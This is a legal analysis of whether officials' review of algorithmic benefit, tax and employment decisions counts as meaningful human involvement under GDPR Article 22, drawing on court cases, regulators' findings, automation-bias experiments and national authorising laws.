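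The second judgment is more convincing than the first because the court also examined the controls meant to detect advisers who ignored the instructions. But most of these findings concern how the AMS had designed the process. PPC Land's detailed account of the judgment gives no figure for how often advisers corrected a score, although a pilot had been running since late 2018. A court reviewing a system already in use should want that figure. The duty to document was also narrow. It applied when the jobseeker disagreed with the adviser, so an adviser who copied the score would have left little record if the jobseeker did not object.

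The court did not allow an ordinary appeal, but the regulator could still file an extraordinary one, according to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025). Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reads the ruling as support for continued use of the algorithm. However, the AMS had to delete all the data and the project is over, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, so the case now matters as a precedent.

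Authorities should be careful about relying on the AMS judgment in a fraud case. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that decisions on unemployment benefit involve the exercise of public authority, but job counselling does not. Advisers also spoke with jobseekers during counselling, whereas an official who reviews fraud flags may never speak to the claimant. A benefits office that cites the judgment to defend a desk review needs to show what took the place of that conversation.

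### Uber and Ola

The best-known European ruling on token human review concerns a private company, Uber. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its software only detected signs of possible fraud and that specialised staff then investigated and decided. The district court had accepted this in 2021, but the Court of Appeal did not, because Uber had not shown that its staff's part in the decisions was much more than symbolic.

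In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €825 million for unlawful automated decision-making. Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts when it detected suspected fraud or low ratings. The fine covers conduct between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French data protection authority CNIL, describes the regulator's finding as a "complete absence of human intervention". Because the regulator found no human review, the fine does not show how thorough a review has to be.

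The Dutch regulator's fine against Uber supports the point about timing. Monique Verdier, the regulator's deputy chair, said that a human being should have looked at the decisions first, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Uber replied that its policies include human reviews, Sterling reported for Reuters in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. A company can have such a policy and still deactivate drivers without a review, so the appeal may depend on what happened to the drivers rather than on the policy.

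Both cases apply Article 22, which also governs public authorities. Administrative law requires a benefits office to give reasons for its decisions, a duty that a ride-hailing company does not normally owe its drivers. Since Uber could not succeed with a general description of its procedure, an authority that must give reasons should not expect to succeed with one either.

### Written instructions or proof of practice

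Authorities have a respectable argument for relying on instructions. They must know whether a system is lawful before they launch it, when there is no practice to examine. Officials are bound by their instructions, and a court should not presume that they disobey them. One official's carelessness is a fault in that case and need not make the whole system unlawful. The Austrian judgment of 2020 rests on roughly this reasoning.

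The opposing argument starts from the wording of Article 22, which concerns what the decision was based on. The Working Party's example of sham involvement describes what staff routinely do, and SCHUFA likewise depended on how the bank acted once it had the score. The Polish advisers had written authority, but some of their managers would not let them use it. Instructions would not have revealed what happened in practice in any of these examples.

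Much of the disagreement disappears once a court is clear about what it is reviewing. When a regulator or an interest group challenges a system before launch, most of the available evidence is instructions, training and monitoring plans. These can be enough if the monitoring would reveal that officials were routinely approving the system's results. Once the system has been running for a year, the authority also has override rates, time stamps and decided files, and the instructions are much less useful as evidence. In a challenge to one person's decision, the instructions show only what the official should have done.

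The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, has moved towards examining how people work in practice. When it announced its final guidance in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), it stressed that intervention must not be merely symbolic and that time pressure or an unclear system can affect the outcome. The guidance contains questions for organisations about people, technology and design, process, and governance. According to PPC Land, the regulator also warned organisations in an earlier draft not to shift responsibility for the whole process onto the assessor. An organisation comes close to doing so when its manual tells officials to check everything but they have no time to do it.

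### Who has to prove it

The claimant usually has only the letter she received, while the authority knows who opened her file, for how long, and what the screen showed. Requiring her to prove that nobody thought about her case would defeat most claims at the outset, because she would first have to obtain the system's records.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, by contrast, makes the controller responsible for complying with the regulation's basic principles, including lawfulness, and requires it to be able to demonstrate that compliance. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a compensation case about a data breach at the Bulgarian tax agency, the Court of Justice relied on this provision to hold that the controller must prove that its security measures were appropriate. The case did not concern Article 22, but the reasoning applies quite naturally to an authority that claims its officials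 made the decisions.

The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, applies the same idea to risk selection. It says an authority must be able to account for what the official knew about the system and its influence, so that the person selected can defend herself in court. It cites a judgment of 8 December 2020 (ECLI:NL:CRVB:2020:3294) by the Centrale Raad van Beroep (Central Appeals Tribunal), the highest Dutch court for most social security cases. It cites paragraph 4.7 of the judgment again for the importance of giving reasons when an authority has used risk selection. The judgment is therefore useful to a claimant who never learned that software had selected her, but it is weaker authority on how long an official must spend on a file or how often officials must depart from a score.

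In its response to the regulator's findings, the Dutch tax administration (Belastingdienst) summarised one of them as follows: meaningful human intervention did not always follow selection, or the administration had not yet been able to show that it did. A regulator can treat those two failings as the same, but a court deciding one taxpayer's case may want to know which occurred.

The Austrian litigation shows how much depends on which side has to prove its case. In 2020 the regulator thought it enough that reliance on the score alone could not be ruled out in individual cases, which in effect required the AMS to prove that no adviser relied on it alone. In 2025 the court accepted the rules and controls because it saw no sign that advisers would ignore them, which left the regulator to find evidence that they would. The EDPS would start from a "presumption of automation by default" wherever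 people rely heavily on a system's recommendations. This is advice to organisations on how to treat their own systems, but the concern behind it, that an official's signature is little proof of real involvement, applies equally in court.

A workable division lies between these positions. The claimant should point to a concrete sign, such as a decision issued within minutes or a letter that ignores the document she sent. The authority should then have to answer with evidence about her case, not just a description of the usual procedure. Uber's case in Amsterdam followed a similar course. Under this approach, an authority would not have to defend every routine decision against bare suspicion.

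Suppose the woman in the shared house challenges the suspension of 3 March, which an official approved one minute after the flag. The benefits office produces a manual that requires officials to assess every flag, and a certificate showing that this official completed the training. The woman points to the time stamps and to the tenancy agreement she had uploaded in January, which the logs show the official never opened. He handled 140 files that day, and his unit changed the outcome in 3 of 1,200 flagged cases over the previous year. A court could comfortably conclude that he had rubber-stamped the suspension. The strongest evidence would probably be that he never opened the tenancy agreement, the one document he needed to answer the question.

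One minute might have been enough if the system had instead flagged the claimant as dead and the official had checked the name and date of birth against the death register before stopping the payments.

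## How officials' review fails, and how that shows

An official who has the file, the time and the authority to depart from a system's output can still miss its errors. Researchers have tested how well people catch such errors, with mostly discouraging results, although officials do not simply follow the system's output.

### Experiments with officials and caseworkers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two forms of automation bias. People follow a wrong output despite contradicting evidence, or they fail to act because the system raised no alarm. Courts mostly see people whom a system wrongly flagged, because people it failed to flag have no reason to sue.

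Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands on whether people follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction of poor performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. In the first study, which had 605 participants, people followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert. The second study, with 904 participants, found the same and also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants followed a negative prediction more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether an algorithm or an expert had made it. The researchers call this selective adherence.

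The third study, of 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It ran shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, and the researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the civil servants may also have known which answer looked better.

These studies are weak evidence that an authority's officials resist its software, though the authority might cite them for that. They compared trust in an algorithm with trust in an expert, so someone who accepts bad advice from both equally would show no automation bias in these studies.

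Dutch police officers also trusted advice more when it fitted their expectations. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen gave 124 officers three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and asked them to choose between two places to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. Officers rated their trust in the recommendation at about 5.3 out of 7 on average when it matched what they would normally expect, such as robbers fleeing by motorway, and between 4.7 and 5.0 when it did not. Officers who trusted the advice more were also more likely to follow it. Explaining the recommendation made no statistically significant difference.

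Selten and colleagues take this as a sign that officials can correct faulty advice, but only when it conflicts with what they already believe. The experiment measured agreement rather than accuracy, so it does not show how many errors the officers would have caught. But it suggests that if a fraud-detection model flags foreign names and the official also distrusts them, the official's review is unlikely to help.

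The most useful recent experiment concerns benefit rules, although its participants worked for nonprofit organisations and did not decide claims. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, asked each of 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles 45 difficult questions about food assistance. Most caseworkers saw a chatbot's suggested answer beside each question, and the researchers controlled how many suggestions were wrong. Caseworkers without suggestions got 49 per cent of the answers right, and suggestions raised the average by 21 percentage points.

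Wrong suggestions, however, made caseworkers much less accurate. On the questions for which the researchers had prepared wrong suggestions, caseworkers working alone were right 38 per cent of the time, and those who saw a wrong suggestion were right less than 20 per cent of the time. The relative drop was largest, at about two-thirds, on easy questions, which most caseworkers could answer without help.

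The caseworkers also had almost no idea how accurate their chatbot was. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship. They reported following about 70 per cent of the suggestions, and the researchers found no significant difference in agreement between good and bad chatbots. A benefits office could therefore report an override rate of 30 per cent, and appear to review outputs independently, even though its officials could not tell good outputs from bad ones.

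Warnings may not help much either. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) describes a study in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for jobs or loans. Some received advice from a system that ignored gender and nationality, and others from one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned the second group that relying on their system might lead them to discriminate, but this group followed its advice as often as the first group followed the fair system's. In later interviews and workshops, participants said that they put their company's interests above their own view of fairness.

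People also reject correct advice from automated systems. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 per cent of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. How people respond to a system varies with the task and the people, so a court should be wary of any expert who offers a general rate of automation bias.

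### Lack of time, bare scores and fear of blame

Officials in real offices work under pressures that most experiments leave out. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper on child protection in the United States, uses data from 2010 to 2023 to compare places that adopted a screening algorithm with places that had not. Adoption did not increase the number of investigations, but the share that confirmed abuse or neglect fell substantially. *Routinized Deference* attributes this fall to officials who are short of time defaulting to the algorithm's recommendation, and to their work shifting from analysing cases to verifying outputs and handling exceptions. This explanation is less certain than the fall itself, because the data record outcomes rather than officials' reasoning.

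How officials treat a score also depends on how high it is. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores but paid attention to extreme ones. An average override rate can hide this pattern, because officials may often depart from mid-range scores but hardly ever from the highest ones, which are the most likely to lead to a suspended benefit. A claimant with a very high score should therefore ask for the override rate among people with similar scores.

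Showing officials more information about the score does not reliably improve their review. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. An explanation probably helps most when it names a fact the official can check.

Officials can defer to systems that apply fixed rules for a different reason. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a decision-support tool whose entry in a public algorithm register states that caseworkers have the final say. The paper calls this a "comforting but shaky reassurance". It identifies a risk that caseworkers will rely on Avola too much because they believe it simply implements the law and cannot be biased, but it does not measure how often this happens.

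Fear of blame also pushes officials to accept the system's output. An official has to answer for clearing someone who turns out to have committed fraud, but if she wrongly stops a benefit, the claimant bears the loss, at least until an appeal succeeds. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) compares welfare systems partly by whether the state or the recipient bears the loss from false positives. Where recipients bear that loss, agreeing with the system is safer for the official.

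### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands pays parents part of their childcare costs in advance, and the parents pay the rest. The Benefits Service checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. From 2013 to 2020 it used a risk classification model, trained on earlier applications, to predict which applications were likely to be wrong. The model scored applications and changes to them between 0 and 1, and officials examined the highest-scoring ones by hand.

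Those officials did not see the reasons for a high score, and some set out to confirm it, so the model influenced the review as well as the selection. An official who looks for something to support an unexplained suspicion will often find a missing signature or an unpaid invoice.

One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that using this indicator was unlawful and discriminatory. The Service could have checked entitlement to benefits with less intrusive data. It had also kept records of second nationalities that it no longer needed, and in 2018 these still covered about 1.4 million people. It had also used nationality in searches for organised fraud. The authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for these violations in December 2021.

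Officials began much of the worst treatment without the model. In 2013, after press reports about a Bulgarian benefit fraud ring, the tax administration set up a team to pursue childcare agencies and other intermediaries that it suspected of helping people commit fraud. In one case it suspected a childminding agency in Eindhoven, so it stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used the agency, although it had no individual evidence against most of them.

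Parents faced ruinous sums because the authorities read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share of the childcare costs lost the benefit for the whole year. A parent who had received €9,000 and could not account for €300 of her own contribution could owe the full €9,000. The Service also labelled many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an ordinary payment plan.

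Parents could object, but the same organisation handled the objections, and it often took far longer than the law allowed. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the Service for treating 232 families in the Eindhoven case disproportionately harshly. When parents went to court, the Service did not always hand over all the relevant documents.

The Administrative Jurisdiction Division of the Council of State, the highest court for these benefits, upheld the all-or-nothing reading for years. It held that the statute required the Service to demand full repayment. Under that reading, a judge could examine a parent's hardship but could not act on it. On 23 October 2019 the Division changed its interpretation, although the statute had not changed. It ruled that the Service had to take account of the costs a parent had actually paid and could weigh the consequences before demanding money back.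 In a review published in 2021, the Division acknowledged that it had kept to its strict interpretation for too long.

A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the legislature, the government and the courts had all failed these parents, and the government resigned the following month. By the end of 2023, more than 68,000 parents had applied for compensation, and the authorities have since recognised around 40,000 of them as victims. Nobody knows how many of these parents the model selected.

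The algorithm was therefore only one cause of the ruin of thousands of families. It selected some parents, disproportionately those without Dutch nationality, for review by an official who had been given a reason for suspicion but no facts. The strict reading of the law turned small faults into enormous debts. Officials decided to punish whole groups, withhold documents and let objections wait. If the Service had selected files at random, other parents would have been treated the same way. If the law had required parents to repay only what they had wrongly received, biased selection would still have been unlawful, but far fewer people would have gone bankrupt.

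A court therefore cannot establish that a decision was sound just by finding that an official was involved in it. An official might have read every page of a mother's file, correctly found the €300 gap, and still sent her the demand for €9,000. A court that asked only whether the official had exercised judgment would have missed what was wrong with the demand.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

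Polish employment offices give a clearer example of review that almost never changed the outcome. A computer used each jobseeker's answers and personal details, including age, sex, education and disability, to estimate how far they were from the labour market and how ready they were to return to it. It then sorted jobseekers into three profiles, and those in the third could get very little help.

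According to the Polish digital rights foundation Panoptykon, advisers changed the profile in only 0.58 per cent of cases. The advisers' workload and their managers' resistance to changes explain this figure better than the quality of the system does, since a short questionnaire about a person's whole working life is unlikely to be right so often.

The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme on 6 June 2018 (case K 53/16), after a challenge by Poland's Commissioner for Human Rights. It did so because the Polish constitution requires a statute to lay down how public authorities collect personal data, and parliament had left the choice of profiling data to a minister's regulation. The Tribunal did not hold that the advisers' review was inadequate, or decide how often officials must depart from a score. A claimant can cite the judgment against an authority that profiles people without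 a sufficient statutory basis, and can cite the 0.58 per cent figure as evidence of how such review works in practice.

### Green's critique and the replies

Green, a scholar at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, and seven require oversight to be meaningful. He thinks none of these approaches has good evidence behind it, because people are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong.

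He points out that authorities usually adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff. They then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes, which is harder than making the prediction themselves. Training reduces automation bias but does not remove it. When people override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. American judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which increased detention.

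Requiring oversight that does not work creates a false sense of security. A flawed system becomes acceptable because an official signs off on its results, and when the system harms someone, the authority can blame the official. Green gives the example of the Austrian employment service, which praised the objectivity and precision of its jobseeker algorithm but described the result as only a second opinion when critics raised the algorithm's limitations.

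He is also sceptical of high override rates, because an authority should improve or stop using a system that officials constantly need to correct. This is a fair objection to treating frequent overrides as evidence that oversight works. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* uses the documented frequency of rejections to judge whether oversight is merely nominal. This measure exposes offices where nobody ever disagrees with the system, but it would miss the problem with the Los Angeles caseworkers, who disagreed often and without much discernment.

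The main reply is that oversight can work if the authority designs it well and measures the results. Some of the best evidence comes from a case Green cites. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screened reports of child neglect and abuse overrode many of the errors made by a risk tool. Unlike officials who review a bare score, they had information the tool lacked, because they knew what the caller had alleged. Experiments have also found that people use algorithmic advice better if they must make a preliminary decision before they see it. A benefits office could easily adopt this by hiding the score until the official has read the file and recorded a view.

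*Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (EU Policy Lab, 2025), the European Commission's summary of the hiring and lending experiment, similarly concludes that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommends giving decision-makers clear guidance on when to override a recommendation and data about their own performance, and continuously monitoring outcomes.

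The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Green accepts that better design could improve oversight, though he says how much is an open empirical question. Before authorities adopt a system, he would require them to test whether people can oversee it, publish the justification, and obtain democratic approval. Afterwards, they would have to keep tracking overrides. He adds that some systems should not exist even with good oversight, such as one that makes accurate predictions but violates human rights.

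He argues more convincingly that we should not assume review works than that it rarely can work, because much of his evidence comes from laboratory studies and American criminal justice. A court cannot impose his approval procedure on an authority, but it can refuse to presume that an official's check caught the system's errors, and it can ask the authority what evidence it has that such checks catch them.

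### Signs in the case file

Proving automation bias in a single case is difficult. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that it is often hard or impossible to identify the correct outcome that an unbiased official would have reached. Technical, psychological and social causes also interact. Fortunately, a court does not have to diagnose the official. Besides the signs of rubber-stamping, it can look for traces of the other ways in which review tends to fail:

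- The official sought only evidence that could confirm the flag, for example by requesting bank statements but never asking the claimant for an explanation.
- Many people connected to one address, agency or employer received the same measure on the same day.
- Officials clear flagged people of one nationality more often than those of another, although later checks find similar error rates in both groups.
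- The person who handled the objection looked at the same screen and gave the same reason.

Authorities often point out that the claimant could object and that a second official reviewed everything. If that official also started from the risk score, they are likely to repeat the first official's mistake, so the second review adds little. It is worth much more if the second official did not know the score or had to answer the claimant's explanation in writing.

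Some of these signs can have innocent explanations. Identical measures, for instance, are unremarkable if a change in the law affected everyone at an address. One-sided enquiries are harder to explain away. Suppose an official reviewing a flagged case suspects that the claimant lives with an undeclared partner. The official spends hours checking the suspected partner's car registration, parcel deliveries and social media, but overlooks the lease in the file, which shows that the man rents the flat upstairs. The official has not rubber-stamped the flag, but has tried to confirm it rather than establish the claimant's circumstances. A court should give that work little weight as a check on the system.

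## Checking whether a law allows a decision without an official

An authority can still win even if the court finds that no official really judged the case. Article 22(2)(b) of the GDPR lets EU or national law authorise automated decisions, so the court must check whether such a law exists and whether it protects the person well enough. An authority can argue that its officials made the decision and, in the alternative, that the law allowed an automated one.

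### What the authorising law has to contain

A statute that empowers a benefits office to recover overpayments does not obviously authorise software to exercise that power. Under the GDPR's preamble, the legal basis need not be an act of parliament unless the national constitution requires one, but it must be clear and precise, and its application must be foreseeable. An internal manual would not qualify. In Poland, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled that even a minister's regulation was not enough.

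In paragraphs 65 to 72 of SCHUFA, the Court of Justice set out what an authorising law must provide. It took most of the list from recital 71:

- The controller must use appropriate mathematical or statistical procedures.
- It must take technical and organisational measures that keep the risk of errors low and correct the errors that occur.
- It must secure the data in a way that reflects the risks to the person and prevents discriminatory effects.
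- The person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the decision.

The last item fills the gap that Article 22(3) leaves for authorising laws. An authority could object that the Court was answering a question about Article 22(1) and based its remarks on safeguards on a recital. That objection is unlikely to succeed, because the words "at least" leave little room for weaker safeguards. The Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, thinks that national legislatures may design their own safeguards for public bodies, but that a public body should normally offer at least as much protection as a private company must.

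The Court added that an authorising law cannot permit profiling that breaches Articles 5 and 6 of the GDPR, which contain the rules on data quality and legal basis. If a fraud model runs on outdated address records, a parliament therefore cannot make its use lawful by passing a law that allows automated decisions.

The Court of Justice left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law met these conditions. The only possible legal basis was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, which concerns credit scores, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted its validity. That court had to establish whether section 31 authorised fully automated decisions at all and, if so, whether it met the conditions. A judge in a benefit case should take the same two steps, because a statute can regulate scores without allowing anyone to decide on the basis of a score alone.

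Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Regulatory Framework, Procedural Requirements, and Infrastructural Aspects of Automated Administrative Decisions*, compares eleven legal systems and finds that most have no general legal basis for automation by public authorities. The national rules differ mainly in whether they limit automation by kind of decision, kind of technology, or sector.

### Decisions that leave nothing to weigh

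Germany has had three parallel rules on fully automated decisions since 2017. Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (VwVfG), which covers general administration, allows such a decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An authority that cites Section 35a must therefore also cite the provision that permits automation in its field.

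Benefits and taxes have their own rules, which authorise automation directly. Under section 31a of Book X of the Social Code (SGB X), an authority may issue a fully automated decision if there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case. It must also consider relevant facts the person has supplied that the automated procedure would not pick up. Section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (AO) similarly lets tax offices assess, correct and cancel taxes by software alone unless a case gives reason for an official to deal with it.

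The tax rule includes an unusually practical safeguard, a field on the return where the taxpayer can write anything she thinks an official should consider. Filling it in is a reason for an official to handle the return, so she can in effect ask for a human before the assessment, at no cost and without showing that the software is wrong.

Unlike section 35a VwVfG, section 31a SGB X and section 155(4) AO do not expressly exclude discretionary decisions, but discretion is still a good reason to involve an official. When a German authority wants to withdraw a benefit it granted by mistake, the law often protects a claimant who relied on the award in good faith, and software can hardly establish good faith from payment records. Calculating next year's child benefit raises no such question. A court can therefore accept section 31a as authority for the calculation but reject it for the withdrawal.

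Finland adopted a similar rule after a deputy parliamentary ombudsman found in 2019 that the Finnish tax administration had automated its decisions without an adequate basis in legislation. Parliament responded by amending the Administrative Procedure Act. The amendments have been in force since May 2023 and cover public authorities generally.

Under the Finnish rules, an authority may decide automatically if nothing in the matter needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. The decision must follow from rules that people wrote in advance on the basis of the law, which excludes machine-learning models that derive their own rules from past cases. The authority must disclose in the decision that it was automated, and the person must be able to seek a free review by a human unless the authority granted the request. Separate legislation requires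 the authority to document and test the system and to name who is responsible for it.

Letting an official assess the difficult part first is sensible. For example, she might establish that two people share a household before software calculates the benefit. But the result is only as good as her assessment, which a court would have to test as it would any other official's involvement.

The Finnish and German approaches share a weakness. Someone has to decide in advance which cases need no judgement, and the authority usually does this itself. A claimant's best argument is often that her case should never have been automated. To make it, she doesn't have to challenge the whole system, only point to a fact, such as an unusual tenancy, that called for human judgement.

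### Profiling and self-learning systems

The exception for public authorities in Article 40 of the Dutch act implementing the GDPR covers decisions that are necessary to meet a legal obligation or carry out a public task, but not decisions based on profiling. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the legislature had in mind decisions to which a human adds nothing because the law leaves little room for judgment, such as granting child benefit or adjusting a student grant after a parent's income changes.

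Whether a criterion amounts to profiling can depend on why it is used, so lawyers should check the reason for a rule as well as whether it looks simple. If software singles out claims above a certain amount because such claims often contain errors, it is profiling, since it applies a general assumption to an individual. If it singles them out because the statute sets a different rate above that amount, it is only applying the law to an established fact. The regulator adds that a model that marks 1 per cent of applications as risky also profiles the other 99 per cent, by giving them a low-risk profile.

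Article 40 has a more serious defect. Its second paragraph leaves it to the authority to take suitable measures to protect people, although Article 22 of the GDPR requires the law to set out those measures. The regulator objects that this leaves the safeguards to the body they are supposed to bind. It concludes that the paragraph conflicts with EU law and has no effect, so an automated decision by a Dutch authority is lawful only if other legislation provides the safeguards.

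In the regulator's view, the General Administrative Law Act can often provide the necessary safeguards if the authority applies it properly. The act requires careful preparation, a weighing of interests, adequate reasons and a way to contest the decision. The regulator concludes from this that an official probably has to look at the file if the authority holds relevant information that the software cannot read. It also concludes that the system should detect likely mistakes that disadvantage the claimant, as well as those that cost the authority money. Vulnerable groups may need further safeguards, such as a chance to speak to the person handling their file before the decision.

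The regulator wants each authority to record in its data protection impact assessment whether the general act is sufficient for a given system. This is slightly at odds with the regulator's objection to Article 40, because the authority again judges its own safeguards. But here the safeguards come from a statute, so a court can enforce them whatever the authority concludes.

France allows more automated decisions than the Netherlands does, including ones that involve profiling, but restricts systems that change while in use. A 2018 law let authorities take individual decisions solely on the basis of an algorithm. Opponents in parliament challenged it before the Constitutional Council, which reviews laws against the constitution. In decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, the Council upheld the rule because of its safeguards. The authority must disclose that it used an algorithm and explain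 on request how it worked. The person must be able to appeal, and the authority cannot decide that appeal by algorithm alone. The algorithm also cannot use sensitive data.

The Council also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and its development, so that the authority can explain to the person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how the system processed her case. An authority therefore cannot base a decision solely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the authority's control and approval.

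The French rule is narrower than a ban on machine learning. An authority could train a model on past cases, approve the finished version and leave it unchanged until the next approval, so that the model does not rewrite its rules between one claimant and the next. A challenge to a complex model has a better chance if it argues that nobody can explain the model in the detail that the Council demanded. The rule requires human control over the system, but it does not ensure that a human looks at each case before the decision takes effect.

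### Authorisation sector by sector

Estonia automates widely but has no general statute on automated decisions. As Ferrari Zumbini explains, it authorises them in the law for each sector. The Taxation Act, for example, lets the tax authority issue orders and other administrative acts automatically, without an official's direct involvement. A project to reform Estonia's administrative procedure law would introduce common rules.

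When parliament authorises automation sector by sector, it is fairly easy to tell whether it has permitted automation in a particular field. But a provision that allows automatic orders does not by itself give the taxpayer a human reviewer or reduce the risk of errors, so a court has to look for those safeguards in general procedural law, much as the Dutch regulator does.

Austria's rules arose from a concern about who is responsible for a decision. Written decisions normally need a named official's approval. The Constitutional Court accepted automation in principle, but required a specific law that attributes the decision to the competent authority and removes the signature requirement. For taxes, the Federal Tax Act treats automated decisions as approved by the authority. Ferrari Zumbini notes that the court's rulings concern deterministic algorithms, such as fixed if-then rules. This deemed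 approval only establishes who is responsible. It does not mean that anyone considered the case, and it should not count as human intervention under Article 22.

The case of the woman in the shared house, whose payments software suspended overnight on a model's flag, is a useful test of these laws. The likely answers differ a good deal:

| Country | Would the law allow the suspension? |
|---|---|
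| Germany | Probably not, because an unclear household is a reason for an official to handle the case |
| Netherlands | Not without a specific law, because the suspension rests on profiling |
| France | Possibly, if the authority disclosed the algorithm, can explain it in detail, controls its rules and used no sensitive data |
| Estonia | Only if the law on that benefit permits automated decisions |
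| Finland | No, because the household needs case-by-case consideration and a learned model is not a set of rules written in advance |

Even in France, the authority would need grounds in benefits law to stop the payments, because permission to automate a decision does not give the authority a power it otherwise lacks.

### Italy's requirement of a human in the process

Italian administrative courts were stricter in a series of cases about assigning teachers to schools. According to Galetta and D'Ancona's *Italy* (2026), the regional administrative court of Lazio had treated automated procedures as incompatible with the legal framework and with protecting the people affected. The Council of State corrected that position in judgment 2270/2019. It welcomed automation for standardised, high-volume procedures, but required that the people affected and the judge be able to know and examine the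 rule the software applied.

In December 2019, judgment 8472/2019 accepted that algorithms might also have a place in discretionary decisions, and it set out three principles. People must be able to know that an algorithm exists and understand its logic. The algorithm must not discriminate. Under the principle of non-exclusivity, the process must include a human contribution that can check, validate or refute the automated result. Judgment 881/2020 confirmed all three principles.

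Italy's Council of State derived the principle of non-exclusivity partly from Article 22 of the GDPR, but its version is stricter. Article 22 lets a legislature authorise a decision made without a human, as long as the person affected can obtain human intervention. The Italian principle requires a human to take part in the process that leads to the decision.

The Council of State's reasoning should also apply to benefits and taxes, because it did not rely on anything specific to schools. Benefits offices also use software to handle large numbers of similar cases. The consequences can be worse there, since a claimant whose benefit stops may have no income, while a teacher whom a program sends to a distant province still has a salary.

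But the teachers' case also differs from a simple benefit calculation. The program ranked thousands of people against one another, so a teacher could not tell from her own file whether the result was right. A benefit claimant can often recalculate her entitlement from the statute and her income. When she can, a published rule and a prompt correction may protect her as well as an official who checks the sum beforehand. Scoring claimants for fraud with a model more closely resembles the teachers' case, because each score again depends on other people's data.

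The Council of State's authority is limited too. Italian tax disputes go to specialised tax courts, and most social security disputes go to ordinary courts sitting as labour courts. The Council of State does not hear appeals from these courts, though they may find the teacher cases persuasive.

Italian legislation also provides for automation that a strict reading of the principle would seem to rule out. Article 36-bis of Presidential Decree 600/1973 has long required the tax administration to use automated procedures to check the arithmetic and deductions in returns. The taxpayer receives a notice of any discrepancy and can supply explanations before enforcement begins. Galetta and D'Ancona also describe traffic rules that permit the automatic evaluation of speeding and missing insurance. The Court of Cassation accepts this evaluation only where the authorities have technically approved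 the detection device. The principle is easiest to reconcile with such rules if it requires that an official be able to intervene, not that an official approve every result.

Italy's parliament has now written part of this approach into statute. Article 30 of the 2023 Public Contracts Code adopts the case law for procurement. Article 14 of Law 132/2025, the general law on artificial intelligence, covers the whole public administration. It allows authorities to use AI only to support their work, and the person who takes the decision keeps the power to make it and sole responsibility for it.

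Article 14 of Italy's AI law is most naturally read as banning benefit decisions taken by AI alone. The law uses the definition of AI in the EU's AI Act, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs. That definition usually excludes a program that only applies rules written by people. Article 14 is therefore more likely to cover a fraud model than a program that calculates pensions, and a claimant challenging the pension program's decision has to rely on the older case law.

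### A human before the decision or after it

Italy's non-exclusivity rule requires human involvement before a decision is final, while the French and Finnish rules mainly provide it afterwards, if the person asks. SCHUFA requires that a person can "obtain" human intervention and challenge the decision. This wording readily allows later review, so EU law probably does not require every country to follow Italy.

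The strongest argument for having an official check a decision before it takes effect is that some harm cannot be undone. If a family loses its home because its benefits were stopped, paying the arrears months later does not give the home back. Later review also helps only people who ask for it, and those who most need the money may not understand the letter or may miss the deadline. It can also be slow, as parents in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal found.

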